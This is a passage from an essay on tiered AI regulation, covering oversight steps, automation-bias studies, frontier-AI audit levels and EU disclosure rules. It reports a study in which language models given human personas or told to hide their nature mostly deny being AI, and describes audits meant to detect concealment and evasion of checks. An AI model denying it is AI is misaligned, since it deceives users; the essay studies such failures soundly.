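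The case for regulating developers as entities starts from this last point. Some of the most dangerous decisions at an AI company apply across models, such as who can copy the weights, how well the test machines are isolated, who reads the logs, and what happens when something goes wrong. The four break-ins involved four models, but one supplier and the same kind of misconfiguration, which went unnoticed from January to July. An inspector who examined each model separately could have missed what the break-ins had in common, while one who examined the company would at least have had a reason to ask whether the test machines were offline. Entity rules also work better when models change every few weeks, because they still apply to the company after a model is replaced.

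The weakness of entity-based rules is that somebody has to decide which entities to regulate, which means relying again on revenue, headcount and the other measures that miss small developers. A well-run company can also release a harmful model, and a hospital can't judge whether that model is safe to use in triage from rules about how the company is run.

Because the approaches fail in different ways, it makes sense to combine them. A developer could come under entity duties, such as securing its weights and isolating its test machines, as soon as it plans a training run above a certain size. Capability tests during and after training would determine which protections each model needs. When a hospital or bank uses the model, the existing rules for that domain would still apply. Reports of actual harm and data on how widely people use a model could bring developers with smaller training runs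 under the entity duties too. Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that no single metric is enough for setting thresholds, and that lawmakers should be able to replace the metrics as well as update the numbers.

How lawmakers combine the criteria matters as much as which criteria they choose. Suppose that there are ten dangerous models, of which eight are above the compute threshold, six come from companies above the revenue threshold, and five meet both criteria. A law that requires both would cover five of the ten models, while a law that requires either would cover nine. The American states require both for their heaviest duties, while the EU lets its regulator designate a model on other grounds even if it is below the compute threshold. The American approach exempts more companies that pose no danger, and a rule based on revenue alone would make no sense because it would also cover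 businesses such as supermarket chains. But a law could use a model's test results as the alternative to compute without covering those businesses.

A combined scheme costs more to run and can still leave gaps between its parts. The man with chest pain may fall into one of them. His chatbot isn't a medical device, its mistake wouldn't be a catastrophe, and its developer may have isolated every test machine. Usage data could at least show that millions of people were asking the model about their symptoms. A regulator could then treat medical advice as one of the model's uses, even though the company never listed it.

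## What stricter oversight adds, and how well it works

A risk level matters only because a higher one brings in more people with more power over the system. Suppose a hospital's triage tool ranks elderly patients with chest pain too low. Seven common steps, roughly from lightest to heaviest, give someone a chance to catch the fault or limit the damage.

| Step | What happens | Failure it can catch | What can get past it |
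|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The hospital examines its own tool | Dangers nobody had thought about | Dangers the hospital would rather not find |
| Expert review | An outsider reads the assessment and test results | Poor data, weak tests, a risk level that is too low | Anything missing from the documents |
| Human decision | A nurse settles each patient's place in the queue | A wrong ranking for a particular patient | Errors that look plausible |
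| Independent audit | Outsiders test the tool and compare records with practice | Bias across many patients, false claims | Changes made after the audit |
| Prior approval | An authority can refuse permission to launch | A launch the hospital wants despite known risks | Faults that appear only in use |
| Continuous monitoring | Someone tracks results after launch | Declining accuracy, new kinds of patient, rare harms | Harm that is permanent by the time it shows up |
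| Power to stop | Someone can switch the tool off | Further harm from a known fault | Faults nobody has noticed |

An off switch costs little to install, and it is at the bottom of the table only because using it can close a service. Heavier steps don't always catch errors that lighter ones miss. If the tool ranks elderly patients two places too low on average, a nurse who sees one ranking at a time will rarely notice, but an audit of 5,000 old cases probably would. The nurse might still help a patient whose pulse someone typed in wrongly this morning, which the audit can't do.

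Extra checks add less if they share a weakness. Two checks that each catch half of all faults will together catch three-quarters if their misses are unrelated. If both rely on the same file from the developer, they will tend to miss the same faults, and together they may catch barely more than half.

### Duties at Canada's four levels

Canada's rules for automated decisions show how the steps accumulate. In the 2023 text of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set these duties:

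| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
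| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since amended the directive, but the requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter at higher levels, according to 2026 guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Whatever the level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

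Level III also requires the deputy head's approval, so a department that scores just below the threshold avoids both that requirement and the one for a human decision.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, an expert reviewer should first check the department's questionnaire and confirm the risk level, and shouldn't continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy and security, typically over one to three months, but doesn't have to reproduce the system's results. At Level IV, the experts must write at least two independent reports, which makes it less likely that they all miss the same fault.

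Peer review provides the second opinion that self-assessment needs, but it starts only at Level II. If a department wrongly rates a system at Level I, no peer reviewer will see the mistake. An outside check of the level would have been most useful for systems like the Employment Insurance tool, which was rated at Level I.

The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay her. The guide counts payment as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to document it and to pay the reviewer's institution where possible. It also warns against departments reviewing each other's work. The reviewer can't block the launch, and the department may reject her recommendations if it gives reasons. Her report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program.

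In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the peer review of a Level II system that sorts applications for Canadian temporary resident visas by risk. Officers make all refusals, which is more human involvement than Level II required. But the review mainly examined the model, not how officers used its results, so it couldn't show whether the sorting affected their decisions. Das and colleagues also read applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that delay, which an officer's final decision can't undo, was a serious burden that the impact assessment didn't adequately capture.

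The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed training and senior approval at all four levels. Under the proposal, staff could override even a Level I system, and departments would record complaints and overrides. At least part of the proposal seems to have taken effect, since the 2026 guidance requires departments to approve their assessments. The record of overrides may be the most useful part. If officers accept 10,000 recommendations in a row, either the system is very accurate or the officers aren't really checking it, and reviewing a small sample of those cases would show which.

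The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how each system complies with the directive and submit it before launch. That would give the Secretariat a record of what each official had promised, but it wouldn't verify that the systems complied.

### Graded oversight in biomedicine

Biomedicine has graded its oversight for decades. Three American schemes show that "stricter" can mean more reviewers, more evidence or more physical barriers.

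In ethics review, the number of reviewers rises with the risk. Under the federal rules for research on people, some low-risk studies, such as many anonymous surveys, are exempt from review by an ethics board. A study that poses no more than minimal risk and uses only listed procedures, such as taking a small blood sample, can get expedited review from the chair or another experienced member. Other studies go to the full board. The expedited reviewer can approve a study but can't reject it, which prevents hasty refusals but not hasty approvals.

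The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more evidence for riskier medical devices. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, most of which can go on sale without prior review. Class II includes many infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs. Their makers usually show, through a route called 510(k), that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves, and normally requires premarket approval. For this, the maker must give the FDA valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can instead use the De Novo route, which doesn't require comparison with an earlier device.

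The 510(k) route avoids a lot of repeated testing, but reviewers compare each new device only with an earlier one. If every new model differs slightly from the last, the tenth may differ a good deal from the first, even though no reviewer saw a large change.

Laboratories that handle microbes add physical barriers. At biosafety level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that don't consistently make healthy adults ill. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella, and staff use enclosed cabinets for work that could create infectious droplets or splashes. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease, such as tuberculosis, when inhaled, and the laboratory keeps air flowing inwards. At level 4, staff handle viruses such as Ebola inside sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe, because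 growing large amounts of a germ is more dangerous than handling a small sample.

Barriers don't depend on anyone judging each experiment correctly. A scientist who underestimates a virus in a biosafety level 4 lab is still wearing a protective suit. But someone has to check that the barrier is in place, as Anthropic's supposedly offline tests showed.

### Recalls of medical devices

Researchers can use the FDA's records to compare devices that took different routes to market. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious kind. Of the recalled devices, 80 took the 510(k) route, 21 went through premarket approval, and 8 were exempt from review.

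This is weaker evidence for premarket approval than it looks, because far more devices take the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2021) followed about 28,200 devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017 and 310 that it had given premarket approval. Manufacturers recalled about 11% of the 510(k) devices and 27% of those with premarket approval. The rate of the most serious recalls was about seven times as high in the premarket approval group.

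The FDA sends devices to the stricter route because they can kill people, so clinical trials are not what makes pacemakers dangerous. A fault that would be a nuisance in a wheelchair can be an emergency in a pacemaker. Manufacturers and doctors may also watch Class III devices more closely, and so find more of their faults. A recall is partly a success of oversight, because it shows that someone noticed a problem and acted on it.

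Both comparisons are subject to selection bias. The first doesn't adjust recalls for the number of devices that took each route. The second does, but it still compares different kinds of devices, such as pacemakers and wheelchairs. To measure the effect of the review, researchers would need to compare similar devices that took different routes. They could study a type of device before and after the FDA moves it to another class, although its design and use may change over the same years. OSHA chose some inspections at random, but nobody assigns devices to routes at random.

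### Whether ethics review protects participants

There is even less evidence on how well ethics review works. In *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, Abbott and Grady (2011) found 43 studies of American ethics boards. The studies provided a good deal of information about how boards work and how much their decisions vary, but didn't establish how well the boards protect participants.

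It would be hard to run an experiment measuring how many injuries review prevents, because few people would agree to let researchers run risky trials without it. Comparing the years before and after review became compulsory doesn't help much either. The United States passed its main law in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Doctors' attitudes, patients' expectations and the risk of being sued also changed in the same period.

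There is better evidence that boards can fail. *Human Subjects Research*, a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the agency's investigators invented a company and a study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens. One commercial board approved the study, and two others rejected it. The test doesn't show how often boards make such mistakes, but it does show the danger of letting applicants choose their reviewer, since a company needs only one board to agree.

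Ethics review may also prevent harm that never appears in a board's records, because researchers who expect questions about consent and safety may plan better studies. But it can delay useful research. The lack of evidence is a reason to measure both effects before using ethics boards as a model for AI, but it doesn't show that the boards do nothing.

### Human oversight and automation bias

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The strength of these measures should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For some uses of biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance, at least two people must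 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A clinician may follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, or fail to act because the software raised no alarm.

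Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw images explaining the predictions. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

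Experienced reviewers are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

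These numbers can be used to ask whether a human decision improves on the software's. If a share *w* of the suggestions are wrong, the radiologist's overall accuracy is

accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + *bw*

where *a* is her accuracy after a correct suggestion and *b* her accuracy after a wrong one. The software alone would be right 1 − *w* of the time.

| | Wrong suggestions: 30% | Wrong suggestions: 10% |
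|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 70% | 90% |
| Inexperienced radiologist with software | 62% | 74% |
| Very experienced radiologist with software | 71% | 79% |

In this calculation, the very experienced radiologist barely improves on software that is wrong 30% of the time, and when the software is better, both radiologists are less accurate than the software alone. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that radiologists behave the same way when wrong suggestions are rare, although they might trust the software more. The experiment also used invented suggestions instead of ones from a real product. But it shows that a final human decision isn't automatically a safeguard.

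Recent studies of language models also show mixed results. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested conditions closer to practice by giving doctors spoken suggestions during simulated consultations. It also found signs of overreliance.

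People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Human oversight therefore has to discourage people both from following bad advice and from ignoring good advice. A warning not to trust the software may reduce the first mistake but increase the second.

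There is only weak evidence that reviewers judge software's recommendations better when they can see its reasons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that wasn't statistically significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check.

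This suggests giving reviewers something they can check quickly, such as the original pulse reading, and asking for their own judgement before they see the software's. An employer could also add a few cases with known errors to staff exercises and count how many of the errors staff catch. In a checklist, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) also stresses that human oversight works only if it is designed well and the conditions around it are right. The supervisor asks for more formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk is high.

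Under the rule in *AllotNet*, software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. A human therefore makes the decision that could wrongly deny someone aid. The rule protects people less in an emergency department, where a patient can die waiting in the queue without being rejected.

Lawmakers can reasonably require a human decision even if it doesn't make the average result more accurate. A person can notice something absurd that the software wasn't built to detect, listen to an applicant who says her file is wrong, and answer for the outcome. But if lawmakers want to reduce errors, they should ask for evidence that the people and the software make fewer errors together.

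### Levels of assurance for frontier AI

Much of the relevant evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that developed it, so the strength of a check depends largely on what outsiders can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | Can catch | Can miss |
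|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing from outside, with some internal information | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; partial access to model internals, safety records and staff | Negligence; a selective choice of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
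| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

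The levels describe how good the audit is rather than how dangerous the model is. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors might report that they found no evidence of a dangerous skill in three weeks of testing. In an AAL-2 audit, they could also report that they had reproduced some of the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The public might hear both described as "independently audited", and a law that requires an audit without specifying a level leaves it unclear which one the company needs.

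Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Even a developer that wants the strongest checks therefore can't get them yet.

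They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of a well-protected public chatbot can be accurate and still miss an internal model with fewer safeguards, or a change to the chatbot's filters the following week. An audit of only Anthropic's products could have missed all of the company's break-ins, because they happened during testing.

Companies have reasons to limit the access this kind of audit requires. Auditors who can copy a model's weights could leak them, and they may see confidential data or trade secrets. Proposed safeguards include secure rooms, monitored computers and splitting sensitive work between auditors. Under the same proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it. Otherwise, a company could get a clean report by hiding the worst evidence.

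Independence requirements also get stricter as the level rises. At AAL-1, auditors mainly disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds limits on moving between auditor and developer, and on how much an auditor can rely on one client for income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The medical gel case shows why, since a reviewer who competes for customers has a reason to be lenient. Funding audits through a levy on all developers and having a public body assign the auditors would remove much of that incentive, although the body would still have to choose competent auditors.

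### Who has time to do it

The paper's rough estimates put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the two highest levels at several million dollars a year. If ten developers each had an AAL-2 audit every year, the total cost would be about $10 million a year or more. Qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money, because they need to understand model testing, computer security and company governance, and the developers want to hire people with the same skills.

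Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because using them would reduce the burden on governments. They propose a separate non-profit body to check the auditors. It could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the standards would be subject to government approval. That body would need expert staff, as would any regulator that has to decide what to do about a bad report.

Ethics review shows how limited this second layer of oversight can be. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year, and the health department's research protection office aimed for three or four routine inspections each year. At the FDA's rate, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years.

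Human oversight of individual decisions has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking every decision would take 10,000 hours, which would need about six full-time officers at 1,600 hours each. If the office has only two, they have less than two minutes for each decision, even if they do nothing else. The office could have them check a third of the cases properly, starting with refusals, or approve all of them at a glance. A rule that requires a human signature on every decision pushes the office towards approving them at a glance.

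## Minimal disclosure

Minimal disclosure is a short public notice or label that covers little beyond the use of AI and a few key properties. For example, a benefits office with two minutes for each decision can't check much, but it can tell applicants that software is involved and leave them to object. Minimal disclosure takes three forms. A notice is for people dealing with an AI system, and might be a line at the top of a chat window. A label goes on AI-generated pictures, recordings or text. A fact sheet lists the same few properties for every product, like the nutrition panel on a food packet.

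These disclosures, like the waiting-room sign about medical software, are quick to read but hard to verify. A viewer can't tell from the label alone whether it is accurate, and can't assume that an unlabeled photograph is real.

### Notices and labels in the EU

The EU's main rules on notices and labels have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out four duties, some for providers, which supply a system under their own name, and others for deployers, which use one professionally. Each duty has an exception for fighting crime.

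| Situation | Who discloses, and how | Other main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A person interacts directly with an AI system | Provider, through a notice | It is obvious that the system is AI |
| A system generates images, audio, video or text | Provider, through a mark that software can detect | Standard editing |
| A system infers emotions or categorises people by their biometric data | Deployer, through a notice | None |
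| A deployer makes a deepfake, or publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer, through a visible or audible disclosure | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says older systems have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Deployers may use a standard set of EU icons for some labels, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*.

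Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. More notices could cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see everywhere. But the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as when a chatbot gives health or financial advice, talks to children, or acts as a companion. The duty therefore increases with risk, but only in how often people are given the same information.

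Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor a general statement that a website uses AI satisfies the duty on its own. A provider can omit the notice only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI, as with a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they will apply only after formal adoption, once every language version is ready.

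The first duty depends on whether a system interacts with people, not on the risk it poses to them. Shoppers must be told that a chatbot recommending running shoes is AI. A triage tool that ranks patients in the background doesn't interact with them, so Article 50 doesn't require the hospital to tell them about it. A separate article requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but lawmakers have delayed that duty until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act requires more notice for shoppers than for emergency patients, although data protection law may fill some of the gap.

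The labelling duty has a gap too. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media, and neither do platforms that only host the posts. The software's provider still has to add the machine-readable mark, but viewers can't see it. Viewers who learn to assume that unlabelled videos are real may become easier to fool.

### A fact sheet for AI models

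Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, proposes that developers of base models publish a fact sheet with each new model. He wrote the proposal for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules for them. The sheet could contain

- the date when the training data ends;
- the release date;
- the languages that the model supports;
- the location of the company's headquarters;
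- links to the terms of service and related policies; and
- results on standard benchmarks, if these are well established and easy to produce.

The best argument for such a short list is that a long report costs a small company as much to write as a large one. A £200,000 safety report takes a fifth of the budget of a firm that spends £1 million a year, but only 0.02% of the budget of one that spends £1 billion. Perault adds that start-ups may have no lawyer to protect them from penalties for mistakes, and that American states may each demand different documents. If small firms can't afford these costs, the largest companies will face less competition. A short sheet also gives rivals no code or methods to copy, and users may read all of it.

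Perault also argues that requiring developers to predict future harms would probably be unconstitutional. American courts usually allow the government to compel commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. As precedent, he cites two cases in which a federal appeals court blocked California rules, one on assessing risks to children online and the other on reporting how social media companies moderate posts. The Constitution may limit what American lawmakers can require, but that doesn't show that the information would be useless.

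The firm's interest doesn't make these arguments wrong, but the list leaves out most of what matters in a high-stakes case. The man who asks a chatbot about his chest pain would learn where the company has its headquarters, but not how often the model misjudges symptoms. The sheet also stays the same length no matter how dangerous the model is.

Perault would exempt companies that adapt someone else's model, because they can't vouch for how the original developer trained it. At most, they would disclose facts they know, such as their location and their own model's benchmark results. A five-person firm that turned an open model into a triage tool would therefore disclose almost nothing, although medical-device law might still apply. Shavell's argument about firms that can't pay for the harm they cause is a reason to require more of such a firm.

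### When a short disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen American and international disclosure policies and finds that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. The Transparency Policy Project, which the three scholars direct at Harvard, describes a successful policy as an "action cycle" in which people learn new facts and change what they do, and companies then improve to compete. The facts have to become part of everyday decisions. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window can do this because people see it while deciding where to eat.

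A review of the book in The American Prospect lists several conditions for success. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the problem, and disclosure must be able to supply what is missing. Performance must be measurable in a way that most people could accept. The people who receive the information must also be willing and able to use it to make better choices.

A disclosure can lose readers at each step. Suppose that half of the patients in a waiting room read a sign about AI, 40% of those understand why it matters, 30% of those could go elsewhere, and half of those do. The sign then changes the behaviour of

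0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of patients

A restaurant might clean its kitchen to avoid losing 3% of its customers, but even the clearest sign has no such effect on a provider when no patient can go elsewhere.

Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, applies this experience to AI and warns that companies may game the rules and that busy consumers may have no real choice. But she shows that a weak rule can improve. American laws of 1933 and 1934 made public companies disclose financial information, but at first the reports weren't standardised and the rules left out railroads and banks. Investors, accountants and rating agencies came to rely on the reports, and Congress strengthened the rules after later crises. This supports starting with a modest disclosure rule if somebody has a reason to keep improving it.

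### Restaurants, drinking water and heart surgery

The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades, a famous success story for short disclosures, is weaker than it first appeared. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and reported in 2003 that grading had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and restaurants' revenue, which hadn't responded to hygiene scores before, began to depend on the grade.

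*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that better data and methods don't support attributing the fall in admissions to grading. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California in the years before grading began. Admissions then fell sharply in 1998 across the region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. Ho and colleagues also point out that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so even an improved study of these years could miss a substantial effect.

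In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of southern California. The southern comparison seems fairer because those counties went through the same outbreak. The grades might have prevented some illness, but we can't tell from these data.

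There is better evidence that grades affect customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that posted San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Posting reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert for only the worst restaurants produced a further 9% decrease, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another. But a grade's reliability depends on the inspection, and the Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

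Drinking water is a harder test because few households can change their supplier. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of the legal standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that at the larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, the policy reduced violations by 30–44% and the more severe health violations by 40–57%.

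This is evidence that disclosure can work even when customers can't leave. Customers could still complain, and managers may have wanted to avoid mailing bad news to every household. But the utilities take many of the water samples themselves, so some of the improvement could have come from changes in sampling.

Disclosure can also make a service worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients to compare the two states with the rest of the country. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led surgeons and hospitals to avoid sicker patients. On balance, treatment cost more and patients' health was worse, especially among the sickest.

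Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very ill patients, of whom 10% die. Her overall death rate is 2.8%. If she turns away the very ill patients, her rate falls to 1%, even though she operates no better. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can notice risks that the adjustment misses, so she may still have an incentive to turn some patients away. A lender that had to publish its software's error rate could similarly improve the figure by refusing to consider people with short credit histories.

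All three disclosures contained a measure of performance, such as an inspection grade or a death rate, but a notice under Article 50 contains none. The Massachusetts result is therefore a reason to publish measured violations, but it is little evidence for or against a sign that only mentions AI.

### Asking an AI system what it is

A notice also works only if someone displays it. A fraudster can leave it out of a chatbot, and a phone call has no screen to show it on. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, propose in *Disclosure by Design* that models identify themselves as AI whenever a user directly asks.

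The researchers tested six models in text and two of them also in speech. In text, each model answered 20 questions, such as "Are you a human?", ten times under each of 35 sets of instructions, for a total of 7,000 exchanges per model. Only a clear statement counted as disclosure, so jokes and evasive answers counted as failures.

When instructed simply to be a helpful assistant, most of the models nearly always disclosed that they were AI. When given a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed it less than 50% of the time. The rate fell further when the model also had to stay in character. When forbidden to admit to being AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time in text. Even after an instruction to always disclose when asked was added, the rate under this prohibition stayed below 25%.

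The tested models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, have been replaced by newer ones that may behave differently. The tests also used only single questions in English. They were finished before Article 50 applied, which the European Commission now interprets as requiring providers to ensure that a system says it is AI when asked. This gives legitimate companies, but not criminals, a reason to avoid instructions that suppress the answer. Self-disclosure also can't help people who never think to ask, as Gausen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a father who hears his daughter's cloned voice begging for ransom money is unlikely to ask whether he is talking to an AI.

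### What people want to know

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is. Each group then imagined a more serious case. Users asked about a headache that had lasted four hours, builders chose a model for a product, and policymakers prepared a briefing on transparency rules. In each case, respondents picked the three kinds of information they would find most useful.

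| Information | North pole (everyone) | Headache (users) | Choosing a model (builders) | Briefing (policymakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 43% | 73% |
| Plain explanation | 74% | 66% | 55% | 54% |
| Confidence | 48% | 39% | 48% | 45% |
| Limits on use | 14% | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| AI label | 14% | 7% | Not offered | 18% |
| "Nutrition label" | 6% | 6% | 12% | 11% |
| Independent audit | 6% | 4% | 13% | 5% |

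Demand for limits on use, such as a warning not to rely on the chatbot for diagnosis, changed the most. Among users, it rose from 12% in the north pole case to 44% in the headache case. Perault's fact sheet doesn't include such limits.

The poor results for AI labels partly reflect the survey's design. Respondents already knew that they were using a chatbot, so a label would have added no information. The "nutrition label" was a link to a public document about the system, which is less convenient than a panel of six facts. Each group also had a different serious case, so differences between the groups may reflect the task as well as the people. Policymakers, for example, were checking a chatbot's answer, not deciding whether to approve a system.

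Only 28% of users said that current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. But what people ask for wouldn't always protect them. A user may be reassured when a chatbot claims to be 96% confident, but she has no way to check that figure, whereas she can at least open a source it cites.

### Where a notice is enough

Smith and colleagues also gave a small group of users three invented stories that show what a notice can and can't do. In one, Aisha sees a picture of an enormous snowbank near her parents' home, can't reach them by phone and gets ready to drive there. The picture is AI-generated. A label would have told her almost everything she needed to know, even though she believed her parents' lives might be at stake. A label can therefore be enough in a serious case if the missing fact is that AI made something.

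In another story, Jordan asks a shopping chatbot for running shoes under $100, and it recommends a pair for $140. A notice is enough to remind him that he isn't talking to a human shop assistant, and he can see the mistake and close the window. The notice wouldn't tell him whether the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation, but the most he can lose is the price of a pair of shoes.

In the third story, Maria is having a heart attack. She asks a chatbot about the pain in her chest and is told that it doesn't seem to be an emergency. She already knew she was talking to an AI, so a notice saying so would have added nothing. She might have gone to hospital sooner if she had been told clearly that the chatbot couldn't rule out an emergency. She couldn't judge the answer herself, and by the time the mistake became obvious, it might have been too late to correct.

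A patient in a hospital that uses triage software is worse off still. She can't judge the software's ranking, and she may be too ill to go elsewhere. A sign saying that the hospital uses AI might even make things worse if staff come to think that patients who don't object have accepted the risk. The same kind of notice can be useful in a benefits office if applicants have a right to appeal and the notice tells them how.

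A better hospital sign, modeled on the water reports, could state that the software ranked 4% of patients over 75 too low last year, and that anyone can ask a nurse to check their place in the queue. Most patients would still be unable to leave, but they would have a specific reason to ask for a check, and embarrassment would give the hospital a reason to reduce the number. Someone would first have to measure that error rate, and patients would have to trust the hospital's figure unless an outsider could check the records.

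## Full-stack disclosure

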